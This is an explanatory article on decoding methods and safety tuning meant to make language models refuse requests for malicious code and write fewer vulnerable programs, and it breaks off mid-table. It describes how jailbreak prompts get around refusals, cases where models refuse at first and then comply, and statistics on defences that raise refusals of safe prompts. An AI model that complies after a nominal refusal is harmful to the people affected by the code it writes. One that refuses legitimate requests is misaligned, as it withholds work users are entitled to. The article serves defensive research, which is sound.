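# Decoding and safety tuning to reduce unsafe code from language models

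## What is unsafe code, and how does a language model write it?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Software then picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process, producing sentences or computer programs. Some of those programs are unsafe. Researchers have tried to make unsafe code less likely in two ways. Decoding methods change how the software picks the next token, and safety tuning trains the model further so that it assigns different probabilities.

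Unsafe code is either malicious or vulnerable. Malicious code, such as a script that steals passwords, is meant to do harm. Vulnerable code has a legitimate purpose but contains a flaw that an attacker could exploit.

### Malicious code and vulnerable code

Suppose someone asks a model for a script that collects the passwords saved in a colleague's browser and sends them to an outside address. The request itself is harmful, so better code wouldn't make the answer acceptable, and a well-written script would do more damage than a buggy one. The model should refuse or offer something legitimate instead, such as advice on protecting saved passwords.

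*Code as a Weapon* (Young and Moody, 2026) argues that complying with a harmful request is more serious when a model writes code than in ordinary chat. A coding model can return a working keylogger (a program that records keystrokes), whereas a person must still put a harmful explanation into practice. Test collections often mix requests for code with requests for knowledge. Young and Moody had five language models sort 6,675 prompts from eight published collections, and the majority vote labelled 4,748 as requests for executable code and 1,923 as requests for harmful security knowledge. A refusal rate that combines both kinds is a poor measure of how often a model supplies working malicious software.

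Now take a web developer who asks for a function that removes a subscriber's e-mail address from a database. Databases accept commands in a language named SQL, and a model might write the central line in either of these forms:

```python
# Vulnerable: the address becomes part of the command
db.execute("DELETE FROM users WHERE email = '" + email + "'")

# Secure: the address travels separately, as data
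db.execute("DELETE FROM users WHERE email = ?", (email,))
```

Both lines delete the right record when the visitor types an ordinary address. The first inserts the visitor's text directly into the command, so a visitor who types a quotation mark followed by SQL can change what the command does, and perhaps erase other people's records. The second has a question mark where the address will go, and the database treats the address only as data. Fu, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *Constrained Decoding for Secure Code Generation*, summarise the rule as separating untrusted data from instruction. This developer has a harmless purpose and needs a safer program, so a refusal would not help.

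The flaw in the first line is SQL injection, or CWE-89 in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of types of software flaw maintained by the American non-profit MITRE. *PurpCode* (Liu, Diwan and colleagues, 2025) puts the catalogue's size at 943 entries. The entries range from broad classes, such as improper checking of input, to particular mistakes, such as reading past the end of a block of memory (CWE-125). Researchers use CWE numbers to choose which flaws to test for, and most results on vulnerable code cover only a few dozen of them.

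A method that reduces one kind of unsafe code may not reduce the other, and may hinder efforts to do so. A model that refuses every request for a password stealer may still insert e-mail addresses directly into SQL queries, which leaves them open to injection. Liu and colleagues found that a model trained to avoid flaws can learn to write no code at all, because an empty answer contains none.

### One step of generation

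Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a widely used textbook, illustrate the basic step with the words "So long and thanks for". These words are the context. From the context the network computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. In a vocabulary cut down to four words, "all" scores 1.2, "the" 0.9, "your" 0.1 and "that" −0.5. A function named softmax then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. It raises the constant *e* to the power of each score and divides by the total:

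$$p_i = \frac{e^{u_i}}{\sum_j e^{u_j}}$$

Here $u_i$ is the score of token $i$ and $p_i$ is its probability. The four words have probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. The decoding procedure picks one. If it picks "all", that word is added to the context, the network computes new scores, and the probability of "the" rises to 0.77. This process repeats until the model produces a token that marks the end.

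The choice of a single token can determine whether a program is secure. Suppose a model has written a database query as far as `"DELETE FROM users WHERE email = ` and only three tokens can follow. A quotation mark makes the model likely to paste the email address directly into the query. A question mark or a colon starts the secure form, which uses a placeholder (a named one, in the colon's case). The scores below are invented, and the only change is that the question mark's score rises by 0.3.

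| Next token | Score before | Probability before | Score after | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `'` (pastes the address in) | 2.0 | 0.49 | 2.0 | 0.43 |
| `?` (placeholder) | 1.8 | 0.40 | 2.1 | 0.47 |
| `:` (named placeholder) | 0.5 | 0.11 | 0.5 | 0.10 |

A procedure that always takes the most likely token writes the quotation mark before the change and the question mark after it. The chosen token becomes part of the context, so everything after it differs too. After the quotation mark, the code naturally continues by closing the string and adding the variable, while after the question mark it closes the string and passes the address separately. Ordinary decoding does not revise earlier tokens. If the procedure instead samples tokens according to their probabilities, the same change raises the chance of a secure start from 51% to 57%.

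Real models can suggest both safe and unsafe code at such points. In *Asleep at the Keyboard?*, Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues (2021) asked GitHub Copilot, an early coding assistant, to complete a web page that greets a visitor by name. Its third suggestion was vulnerable. The fourth was the same line of code, made safe by passing the name through a function, `escape`, that neutralises any web code hidden in it. Pearce and colleagues attribute such behaviour to training. Copilot's underlying model learned from public code, some of it insecure, and it tends to produce the most likely continuation, which is not necessarily the best one.

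### Standard ways of choosing the token

Greedy decoding always takes the token with the highest probability. The same context always produces the same output, which in prose tends to be generic and repetitive. Random sampling draws each token according to its probability. This makes the output more varied but occasionally produces an odd choice, because the small probabilities of thousands of unlikely tokens add up. A setting called temperature adjusts sampling between these extremes. The software divides every score by the temperature before applying softmax, so a temperature below 1 widens the differences between scores. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, a temperature of 0.1 raises the probability of "all" from 0.44 to 0.95, which is close to greedy decoding.

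*The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) introduced nucleus sampling, or top-p sampling, which removes the unlikely tokens altogether. It collects the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to at least a chosen threshold *p*, sets the probabilities of all others to zero, rescales the rest to add up to one, and draws from them. With a threshold of 0.8, the first version of the database example keeps the quotation mark and the question mark, whose probabilities add up to 0.89. Rescaling changes their probabilities to 0.55 and 0.45, and the colon is removed. The number of tokens kept changes from step to step, and is smaller when one continuation is much more likely than the others. An older method, top-k sampling, keeps the same number of tokens at every step.

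Beam search looks for a whole sequence with a high probability. A sequence's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the most probable first token does not always begin the most probable sequence. Suppose the quotation mark has probability 0.49 and its best continuation 0.5, while the question mark has probability 0.40 and its best continuation 0.9. The first pair has probability 0.245 and the second 0.36, but greedy decoding misses the second pair because it picks the quotation mark first. Beam search keeps several partial texts, extends each of them, and retains the most probable after every step, so it would find the second pair if it kept two texts at each step.

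Holtzman and colleagues found that beam search made GPT-2 repeat itself when it continued stories and articles. Code seems to be different. Fu and colleagues compared nucleus sampling with beam sampling, a form of beam search that draws its candidates at random, on tests for vulnerable code. With six of seven open models, beam sampling produced more programs that were both correct and secure. With the seventh, the two methods did about equally well. The models had no security rule or extra instruction in this comparison. Changing the decoding method can therefore affect the results by itself, and researchers who change something else at the same time can easily credit the wrong cause.

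### Fine-tuning, and where each method acts

The probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are adjustable numbers inside the network. Large models have billions of them. Developers first set the weights by pretraining, which trains the network to predict the next token across a very large body of text. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of material, such as instructions paired with good responses, or pairs of responses in which one is marked as better.

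Training on examples uses a penalty called the loss, which equals −log *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually comes next. If a training example contains the secure database line, a model that gives the question mark a probability of 0.40 has a loss of about 0.9 on that token. At a probability of 0.47, the loss is about 0.75. Training adjusts the weights to lower the average loss over many tokens, which makes the kind of code in the examples more probable.

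Adjusting every weight of a large model takes a lot of memory. *LoRA* (2021) introduced low-rank adaptation, which freezes the original weights and trains a small added set. A network stores most of its weights in matrices, which are large tables of numbers. LoRA adds the product of two thin matrices, *B* and *A*, to a frozen matrix *W*, so the network computes with *W* + *BA*. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives typical sizes of 4,096 rows and columns for *W* and 8 numbers along the short side of *B* and *A*. With these sizes, the full matrix holds 16,777,216 weights and the added pair 65,536, or one for every 256. For GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, the original LoRA paper reported up to 10,000 times fewer trainable weights than full fine-tuning. Prefix tuning also trains few weights, in the form of a short series of numerical vectors placed in front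 of the user's input. Fu and colleagues report that these amount to about 0.1% of a model's parameters.

Methods for reducing unsafe code intervene at four points in the generation step:

- **Weights.** Safety tuning changes the weights, or adds a small trained part such as a LoRA, before anyone uses the model.
- **Internal activations.** Activation steering leaves the weights alone and alters the values that the network computes on the way from context to scores.
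- **Token probabilities.** Some decoding methods wait until the scores exist and shift them, often with the help of an expert model, a second model that its makers have tuned for safety or security. In co-decoding, a small expert model proposes tokens and a rule decides whether to accept them.
- **Permitted tokens.** Constrained decoding forbids certain tokens or patterns, or requires them, whatever their probability.

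Safety tuning is the only one of the four methods that has to retrain the target model, which is the model whose output we want to make safer. The other three need access to the model while it runs. A developer who uses a model through a company's website or programming interface usually cannot read or change its activations, and may not see its full probabilities.

### How researchers measure unsafe code

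Many researchers count vulnerable programs with a static analyser, a tool that examines source code without running it and reports passages that match known insecure patterns. GitHub's CodeQL is the most common in this literature. Pearce and colleagues used its standard set of Python queries, which covered 153 security properties, including the pasting of user input into SQL. Static analysers are fast and work on unfinished projects, but they can miss a flaw in an unfamiliar form or flag a safe program.

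Whether a program works is a separate question from whether it is secure. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced HumanEval, a set of 164 hand-written Python problems. For each problem, the model receives the opening line of a function and a description of what it should do, and the code it writes is run against an average of 7.7 tests. The problems cover algorithms, language comprehension and simple mathematics, so a high score is not evidence that a model writes secure code.

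*CWEval* (Peng, Cui and colleagues, 2025) tests whether the same program is both functional and secure. It has 119 tasks in five programming languages, covering 31 CWE types. The task descriptions involve a risky operation, such as handling a web address supplied by a user, but don't hint that security matters. One set of tests checks that the program does its job. A second set runs the program and checks for insecure behaviour, such as running past a time limit or reading memory outside its bounds when given a hostile input. Peng and colleagues also wrote a secure and an insecure solution for every task, to show that the flaw can occur and that a programmer can avoid it without losing function.

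Five measures recur in the research, under several names.

| Measure | What it counts | Better when |
|---|---|---|
| Security rate | Generated programs in which a checker finds no flaw, whether or not they work | Higher |
| pass@k | Tasks on which at least one of *k* attempts works | Higher |
| Joint score (secure-pass@k, func-sec@k) | Tasks on which at least one of *k* attempts is both correct and secure | Higher |
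| Harmful-response rate (attack success rate) | Harmful requests that receive a harmful answer | Lower |
| Over-refusal rate | Legitimate requests that the model refuses because they resemble harmful ones | Lower |

Chen and colleagues estimate pass@k by generating more programs than they need. If a model writes *n* programs for a task and *c* of them work, the estimate for that task is

$$1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

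The fraction is the chance that *k* programs, drawn at random from the *n*, all fail. Researchers average the result over all tasks. For the joint score, *c* counts only programs that are also secure.

The same programs can score very differently depending on the measure. Suppose a model writes ten programs for one task. Three work, and one of these three is secure. The other seven are broken but contain no flaw that the checker recognises. The security rate is 80%, since eight programs pass the checker. With one attempt, the chance of getting a working program (pass@1) is 30%, and the chance of getting one that is also secure (the joint score) is 10%. With five attempts, the chances of getting at least one such program rise to 92% and 50%. The one-attempt figures apply to a developer who accepts the first suggestion.

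Detecting malicious code requires judging its meaning, so researchers usually use another language model as the checker. Liu and colleagues had Llama-3.3-70B compare each answer with written criteria that ruled out both malicious scripts and instructions that would help an attack. They also used a model to judge over-refusal on basic security questions, counting irrelevant and unsafe answers as well as outright refusals. Over-refusal rates from different studies may therefore measure slightly different things.

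### How often models write vulnerable code

The best-known early figure comes from Pearce and colleagues, who tested Copilot in 2021 and found that about 40% of the programs it completed were vulnerable. They wrote 89 incomplete programs that a careless programmer might finish insecurely, and Copilot's suggestions yielded 1,689 complete programs. In one scenario, much like the example above, Copilot had to write a function that removes a given e-mail address from a database, and 8 of its 12 usable versions were vulnerable. They checked each program only for the flaw that its scenario targeted, and did not check whether it worked.

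Newer models do better, though the flaws remain common. In *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?*, Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues (2026) tested 32 models on CWEval, with 100 attempts at each task. Among the newest flagship models in the study, between 13% (OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol) and 28% (Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro) of programs worked but failed the security test. Since 94% of Gemini's programs worked, roughly three in ten of its working programs had a flaw.

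These numbers are not comparable with the earlier 40% figures, because Pearce and colleagues also counted flaws in programs that didn't work. CWEval's results allow a fairer comparison over time. On the same tasks, 31% of the programs from OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in 2024, worked but were insecure, compared with 13% from GPT-5.6 Sol. For Google's flagship, the share fell only from 31% with Gemini 1.5 Pro to 28% with the newer model, because the numbers of working programs and secure programs rose by nearly the same amount. All of these tasks involve a risky operation, so the share of flawed programs in everyday work could be quite different.

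The rate of some flaws has hardly changed between model generations. Santos de Moura and colleagues found log injection (CWE-117) in nearly all the working programs that could contain it, across every model family and generation they tested. The programs copied a user's message into a log file without removing line breaks, which lets an attacker forge entries.

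## How can decoding make a model more likely to refuse a harmful request?

A model should refuse requests for malicious code, and refusals tend to begin in the same few ways. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) found that Llama-2-7B-Chat, an open chat model from Meta, began 96.1% of its answers to a set of harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". A decoding method can raise the probability of such an opening without changing the model's weights.

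The harmful-response rates in this section come from tests on general harmful requests, such as how to build a bomb or break into a house. None of the papers that introduced the methods below reports a separate result for malicious code or measures vulnerable code.

### How SafeDecoding works

Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) introduced the approach in *SafeDecoding*. They examined the token probabilities of models that were complying with a jailbreak, which is a prompt designed to get around a model's refusals. "Sure" had by far the highest probability as the first token, but "I", "Sorry" and "As", which begin phrases such as "I cannot" and "As an AI", were still among the most likely tokens. A refusal was therefore possible, but ordinary decoding favored a token that ranked higher.

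SafeDecoding needs an expert model, which Xu and colleagues made by fine-tuning the target model. They had the target model answer 36 harmful queries, in 18 categories, twice each. GPT-4 picked out the answers that clearly refused, which left at most 72 training examples. Fine-tuning a LoRA on these took less than a minute. They used the target model's own refusals because an expert trained on refusals from another source might favour quite different first tokens, and the next step depends on the expert and the target having likely tokens in common.

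At each steered position, both models compute probabilities for the next token. The software goes down the two ranked lists until they share at least five tokens, and discards everything else. It then gives each remaining token *x* a new value:

$$P(x) = p(x) + \alpha\,\bigl(p'(x) - p(x)\bigr)$$

Here $p$ is the original model's probability and $p'$ is the expert's. The formula returns $p$ when α = 0 and $p'$ when α = 1. Xu and colleagues used α = 3, which shifts each value from $p$ by three times the difference $p' - p$. The software then rescales the values to add up to one.

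The invented numbers below show the effect on two tokens, ignoring the others.

| First token | Original model | Expert model | New value | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Sure" | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| "I" (opening "I cannot") | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.79 |

In the expert's distribution, "I" is only slightly more likely than "Sure", but in the combined distribution it is almost four times as likely. The formula multiplies the changes in probability that came from the expert's training. If the request is harmless, the two models should give similar probabilities, so the difference is close to zero and the original model's choice does not change.

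The software steers only the first two tokens, and the original model generates the rest alone. Steering every token would require running both models throughout, and Xu and colleagues expected it to make the answers too cautious. They also relied on earlier evidence that the opening largely determines the rest of the answer, since a model that begins by agreeing usually goes on to comply.

### Results, and the cost in refused legitimate requests

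Xu and colleagues tested five open models on HEx-PHI, the set of 330 harmful requests that Qi and colleagues also used. These are the harmful-response rates:

| Model | Ordinary decoding | SafeDecoding |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 2% | 1% |
| Vicuna | 17% | 1% |
| Guanaco | 37% | 1% |
| Falcon | 55% | 16% |
| Dolphin | 89% | 51% |

Llama 2 had little room to improve, but Vicuna, whose safety tuning was weaker, improved a lot. Across six kinds of jailbreak, SafeDecoding also cut Vicuna's harmful-response rate from between 40% and 100% with ordinary decoding to at most 9%. Dolphin is an "uncensored" model, tuned by its developer to comply with any request. Xu and colleagues had to instruct it to reject requests before it would write refusals for the expert's training set, and even with SafeDecoding it failed to refuse about half of the HEx-PHI requests.

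The method seemed to reduce answer quality and speed only slightly. On MT-Bench, a test of general tasks scored out of 10, Vicuna's score fell from 6.70 to 6.63 and Llama 2's from 6.38 to 6.07. Generation took 7% longer per token with Vicuna and 3% longer with Llama 2. Vicuna's expert scored only 3.46 by itself because it refused many harmless prompts, so combining it with the original model clearly helps.

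However, MT-Bench is a weak test of over-refusal because it consists of ordinary tasks in areas such as writing, mathematics and coding. XSTest is a harder test because its 250 safe prompts sound dangerous. In *Root Defense Strategies*, Zeng, Shang and colleagues (2025) found that switching from ordinary decoding to SafeDecoding raised the refusal rate on the safe XSTest prompts they used from 4% to 64% for Vicuna-7B and from 12% to 64% for Llama 3. One prompt asked for the best way of stealing a car in GTA 4. The response with SafeDecoding identified GTA 4 as a video game but was still a refusal.

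*Refusal-Gated Decoding* (Howard, Su and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for Llama-3.1-8B, sampled at a high temperature and judged by a panel of three safety models. SafeDecoding raised the share of XSTest's unsafe prompts that the model refused from 91% to 98%, but it also lowered the share of safe prompts that the model answered from 89% to 56%. The expert model came from Llama 3 rather than Llama 3.1, and this mismatch may explain some of the drop in safe prompts answered.

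The largest loss appears in *SecDecoding*, by Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025). They applied SafeDecoding to a version of Llama 3 8B whose refusals had been removed. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 64.3% to 23.4%, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Each answer in their version of the test is a single token, so SafeDecoding intervenes on the whole answer. Under the same treatment, Qwen2-7B's score fell only from 64.0% to 62.6%. Wang and colleagues steered the first four tokens rather than two and did little tuning of the settings, so these results don't show SafeDecoding at its best, but they suggest that the damage depends heavily on the expert and the settings.

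The size of the benefit is uncertain too. Zeng and colleagues sampled five answers to each request and used Llama Guard, a safety classifier, to judge them. By this measure, Vicuna-7B complied with 89% of the HEx-PHI requests under ordinary decoding and 21% with SafeDecoding, compared with 17% and 1% in the original paper. SafeDecoding reduced compliance in both papers, but their results imply very different levels of safety for the same model.

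### What happens after the opening

Xu and colleagues measured harmful-response rates by searching each response for phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "I cannot", and counting it as harmful if it contained none of them. This method can misclassify a harmless, off-topic answer as harmful, and it can miss a harmful answer that apologises before giving the user what they wanted.

The second error is a particular problem for a method that acts on the opening of a response. Xu and colleagues report that in 31 of 250 responses the model refused at first and then complied. They call these cases rare, though they make up about one response in eight. In an example from Guanaco, the model apologises that it cannot write the requested text, then offers a general overview of the same material in the next sentence.

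The second measure, in which GPT-4 graded responses from 1 (no harm) to 5 (extreme harm), shows how much the phrase search can miss. On the set of jailbreak prompts that produced this example, SafeDecoding cut Guanaco's harmful-response rate, as measured by the phrase search, from 100% to 2%, but the average grade fell only from 4.34 to 2.54. Vicuna's average grade on the corresponding prompts was 1.08, so the problem was much worse for Guanaco.

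Qi and colleagues' experiments help explain both the success and the failure. They started the answers of the base Llama-2-7B model, which had no safety tuning, with a refusal phrase when it was given harmful requests. GPT-4 judged 68.6% of the answers harmful when no phrase was added, 14.4% when they started with "I apologize", and 2.1% when they started with "I apologize, but I cannot". The base model had learned from ordinary text that people who begin a refusal usually finish it. After a short or vague opening, such as one of only two tokens, the model can more easily switch to complying.

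They also compared the token probabilities of safety-tuned models and their base models at each position in harmful answers. The probabilities differed sharply for the first few tokens and much less afterward, so safety tuning had mainly changed how these models begin their answers. If an answer gets past its opening without a firm refusal, the later probabilities do little to turn it into one, and SafeDecoding has stopped acting by then. This is a serious weakness for code, because a working password stealer does the same damage even if an apology comes before it.

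A model's internal values seem to reflect harm later in a response, even when its choice of tokens does not. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) describes inserting, partway through an answer, the special tokens that normally mark the start of the model's turn. The internal values at those tokens separated harmful answers from harmless ones, more clearly as the answer grew longer, while the values at the answer's ordinary words were much less informative. *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via In-Decoding Safety-Awareness Probing* (2026) uses a related signal. The method trains the model to give the phrase "Note that this is illegal and unethical" a higher probability after harmful text than after harmless text, then uses that probability during generation to decide whether to block the answer.

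### SecDecoding: a safety signal from two small models

SafeDecoding requires a tuned copy of the target model, which takes a lot of compute to run when the target has 70 billion weights. Wang and colleagues designed SecDecoding to get the safety signal from much smaller models. They make a safety-tuned copy of a small base model with 1 or 1.5 billion weights. The difference between the two models' token scores shows which tokens safety tuning makes more likely, and the software adds that difference to the large model's scores.

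The training set contains SafeDecoding's 36 harmful queries, with refusals written by a larger and safer model. Wang and colleagues added 18 harmless questions, with the small model's own answers, so that the tuned copy would behave like the original on ordinary requests. The two small models' outputs should then differ mainly when a request is harmful.

SecDecoding works on the scores rather than the probabilities. At step *t*, the large model's scores $z_t$ become

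$$\tilde z_t = z_t + \alpha_t\,(z^{e}_t - z^{b}_t)$$

where $z^{e}_t$ are the small expert's scores and $z^{b}_t$ the small base model's. The strength $\alpha_t$ changes from step to step, unlike SafeDecoding's fixed α:

$$\alpha_t = \alpha_{\text{base}}\,\bigl(1 - e^{-\beta d_t}\bigr)\,e^{-\gamma (t-1)}$$

The quantity $d_t$ measures how much the two small models' probabilities differ. To compute it, the software takes a prepared list of tokens that often appear in refusals or agreements, drops those that both models rate as very unlikely, and adds up the absolute differences between the models' probabilities for the rest. The last factor weakens the steering as the answer gets longer. Wang and colleagues set $\alpha_{\text{base}}$ and β to 10 and γ to 0.05. With these settings, a $d_t$ of 0.20 at the first token gives a strength of about 8.6, while a $d_t$ of 0.01 gives about 0.95. By the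 21st token, the last factor has cut the strength to 37% of what the same $d_t$ would give at the first token.

The following invented example has only two possible tokens, and the small models' disagreement is about 0.20.

| | "Sure" | "I" |
|---|---|---|
| Small base model's score | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| Small expert's score | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Large model's score, before | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| Large model's score, after | 1.3 | 2.7 |
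| Large model's probability, before | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| Large model's probability, after | 0.19 | 0.81 |

Safety tuning lowered the small expert's score for "Sure" by 0.2 and raised its score for "I" by 0.2. The expert now scores the two tokens equally, but these shifts, multiplied by 8.6, are enough to make the large model choose "I" over "Sure".

Wang and colleagues compared the two methods on seven sets of jailbreak prompts. The table gives the average harmful-response rate. All the target models except Qwen2-7B were versions tuned or altered to refuse less.

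| Target model | Ordinary decoding | SafeDecoding | SecDecoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 68% | 13% | 1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 63% | 3% | 3% |
| Qwen2-72B | 88% | 79% | 8% |
| Llama 3 70B | 90% | 71% | 12% |

SecDecoding's advantage is largest with the two big models. For these models, SafeDecoding had to build its expert from a model that no longer refused much, whereas SecDecoding took its signal from a different source. SecDecoding was less effective on another set of jailbreak prompts, where 28% to 44% of responses still contained no refusal.

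These figures have the same weakness as SafeDecoding's, but it is more severe. Wang and colleagues also searched for refusal phrases, and they generated at most 32 tokens of each answer. A model that apologised in its first sentence and complied in its third would have counted as safe. SecDecoding keeps steering after the opening, which might well reduce that behaviour, but we cannot tell from 32 tokens whether it does.

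SecDecoding reduced performance on legitimate tasks less than SafeDecoding did. With SecDecoding, Llama 3 8B's MMLU score fell from 64.3% to 63.6%, and its helpfulness grade on another set of general instructions fell from 4.37 to 4.07 out of 5. Its score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, fell further, from 51.9% to 43.2%.

Running three models slowed Qwen2-72B from 3.7 to 2.5 tokens per second. Wang and colleagues offset this slowdown with speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them all at once. Using the small expert to write the drafts raised the speed to 5.6 tokens per second, faster than the undefended model. Co-decoding for secure code also has a small expert propose tokens, but that expert is trained to avoid security flaws rather than to refuse requests.

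### Changing the prompt, the candidates or the first words

Adversarial Contrastive Decoding also subtracts one set of scores from another, but both sets come from the target model. In *Safety Alignment of Large Language Models via Contrasting Safe and Harmful Distributions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) train two soft prompts, which are vectors placed before the request, as in prefix tuning. The first makes the model more likely to refuse harmful requests, and the second makes it more likely to comply. At every token, the software runs the model with each prompt and subtracts a fraction of the second prompt's scores from the first's. This most penalizes tokens that are likely only with the second prompt. Zhang and colleagues recommend a fraction of 0.4 or 0.5.

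The method reduced the average harmful-response rate across seven models and five sets of harmful requests to 7.6%, from 28.6% with a handwritten safety prompt. It did better than SafeDecoding on models with little safety tuning. With an uncensored version of Llama 2, 4% of answers to one set of requests were harmful, compared with 20% for SafeDecoding. The likely reason, according to Zhang and colleagues, is that an expert made from a weak model is not safe enough to provide a strong contrast. Their method needs no second model, but the target model has to process the context twice at each step.

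RDS, the method in *Root Defense Strategies*, uses a small classifier to choose among a model's most likely next tokens. Zeng and colleagues trained the classifier on the internal values that a model computes for 100 harmful and 100 harmless queries. At every step, the software estimates the internal values that would follow from each likely token and picks the token that the classifier rates least harmful, so an answer can change direction after a bad start. Asked how to steal a car, one model began "The best way of stealing a car is" and went on to call it "not advisable".

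On HEx-PHI, Vicuna-7B complied with 16% of requests under RDS, compared with 21% under SafeDecoding and 89% with no defence. It refused none of the safe XSTest prompts under RDS, compared with 64% under SafeDecoding. Scoring every candidate token halved Vicuna-7B's speed, from 42 to 21 tokens per second. Zeng and colleagues added a small network that predicts the internal values without running the whole model, which raised the speed to 73 tokens per second. RDS can only choose among tokens that the model already considers likely. If none of them leads to a safe answer, RDS can't produce one, and if all of them begin a refusal, the model will still refuse a legitimate request.

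*Gradient-Controlled Decoding* (Chiniya, Scaria and Chaturvedi, 2026) checks the request before the model starts to reply. It uses gradients, which describe how each of the model's weights would have to change to make a given reply more likely. The method computes one gradient for the reply "Sure" and one for "Sorry", then compares both with gradients from known unsafe prompts. It treats the request as harmful only if both match closely, in which case it starts the reply with "Sorry, I can't" and the model continues from there. Setup requires 20 example prompts and no training.

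The separate check makes the method much more selective than SafeDecoding. Chiniya and colleagues tested both on ToxicChat, a collection of 5,083 real user prompts, 366 of which they counted as harmful. Fewer than one in ten of the prompts that SafeDecoding refused were harmful, compared with two in three for Gradient-Controlled Decoding. But Gradient-Controlled Decoding failed to refuse 27% of the harmful prompts, compared with 7% for SafeDecoding. The check also delays the first token by 13 to 18 milliseconds and uses extra memory. The method fixes only the opening words of the response, so the model could still go on to comply.

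Howard and colleagues propose refusal-gated decoding, which has the narrower aim of preserving the refusals a model would give under greedy decoding. Sampling at a high temperature can lead a model to comply with requests it would otherwise refuse. At a temperature of 2, seven models kept an average of 91.9% of their greedy refusals. The software first decodes a few tokens greedily. If they match a known refusal opening, it continues greedily and returns the refusal. Otherwise, it discards them and samples the answer as usual. This raised the share of refusals kept to 98.3% and added between 2% and 4% to the typical response time. The method gives no protection when the model would comply under greedy decoding, and it also preserves mistaken refusals.

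### Requests for malicious code

These results may not extend to requests for malicious code. The SafeDecoding and SecDecoding experts were trained on data from 18 categories, which include weapons, fraud and theft but not malware or hacking. Refusals can extend to subjects outside the training set, and two examples in Xu and colleagues' paper show models refusing to explain how to break into computer systems. But those prompts asked for instructions rather than a program. According to *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (2026), coding models refuse requests for harmful explanations more readily than matching requests for harmful code, so a refusal to explain an attack is weak evidence that a model would refuse to write the code for it.

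These methods are also limited because they mostly strengthen a tendency to refuse that the model already has. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) tested activation steering, which changes a model's internal values rather than its token probabilities, on Codestral-Mamba-7B, a code model with light safety tuning that rarely refuses harmful requests. A simple classifier could use the model's internal values to tell harmful requests from harmless ones almost perfectly, but amplifying the values associated with refusal never produced a refusal. A small increase left the output unchanged, and a larger one turned it into nonsense. Although SafeDecoding and RDS work differently, they face a similar problem if no refusal appears among the likely tokens. Dolphin's 51% harmful-response rate under SafeDecoding is consistent with this.

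SecDecoding may be less exposed to this problem because its signal comes from other models. It worked on large models that had lost most of their refusals, at least when a refusal was counted as a refusal phrase in the first 32 tokens. These were all general chat models, and Wang and colleagues did not test it on a model built for code.

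## How can a small security-trained model guide a larger one?

In co-decoding for secure code, a small expert model trained to avoid security flaws proposes tokens for a larger target model. The results in this section all concern vulnerable code, and none of the papers tested requests for malicious code.

*CoSec* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2024) introduced the approach to avoid the cost of tuning large models, which grows when a developer offers a model in several sizes. The CodeGen family, for instance, has four sizes, from 350 million to 16.1 billion weights. Tuning each one separately takes four training runs, but a single small expert can guide all four.

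### Training the expert

The expert starts as the smallest model in the target's family, so that both models divide text into the same tokens. For CodeGen, that is the 350-million-weight version. Li and colleagues tuned it with LoRA, training about 0.11% of the weights.

The training data came from SVEN, an earlier safety-tuning method. It consists of 710 pairs, each showing a Python, C or C++ function before and after a programmer fixed a security flaw. The flaws belong to nine CWE types, including SQL injection and reading past the end of a block of memory. In the earlier database example, a fix would replace the quotation mark and the pasted-in address with a question mark and a separate value, and leave the rest of the line unchanged.

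The training loss treats these two parts differently. For the tokens that the fix changed, it rewards the expert for giving the secure token a high probability:

$$L_{\text{sec}} = -\sum_i m_i \log S(x_i \mid x_{<i})$$

Here $S$ is the expert's probability for token $x_i$ given the tokens before it, and $m_i$ is 1 if the fix changed that token and 0 if it did not. For the unchanged tokens, a second term keeps the expert close to a model with its original weights, whose probabilities are $B$:

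$$L_{\text{func}} = \sum_i (1-m_i)\,\mathrm{KL}\bigl(S(\cdot \mid x_{<i})\,\|\,B(\cdot \mid x_{<i})\bigr)$$

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two sets of probabilities differ and is zero when they are identical. The total loss is the sum of the two terms. The reasoning is that the changed tokens determine whether a function is secure, while the unchanged ones mostly determine whether it works, so the expert should learn new behaviour only where the fix changed the code.

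### The acceptance rule

At every step, both models compute probabilities for the next token. The software draws a token $x$ from the expert's probabilities and then compares the two models' probabilities for it. It accepts the token if

$$\min\left(1, \frac{B(x)}{S(x)}\right) > 0.3$$

where $B(x)$ is now the target model's probability and $S(x)$ the expert's. If the token fails, the software draws one from the target's probabilities instead. Either way, the chosen token becomes part of the context for both models. Unlike SafeDecoding, which blends two models' probabilities for the first two tokens of an answer, CoSec takes each token from one model or the other and continues to the end of the program.

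Because the threshold is less than 1, the "min" never affects the decision. The formula rejects a token if the expert's probability is at least about 3.3 times the target's, and accepts it otherwise. This contradicts Li and colleagues' description of the accepted tokens as those for which the expert's confidence is high relative to the target's.

The next table returns to the database query, with the target's probabilities from the earlier example and invented ones for the expert.

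| Next token | Target (*B*) | Expert (*S*) | *B*/*S* | Probability with CoSec |
|---|---|---|---|---|
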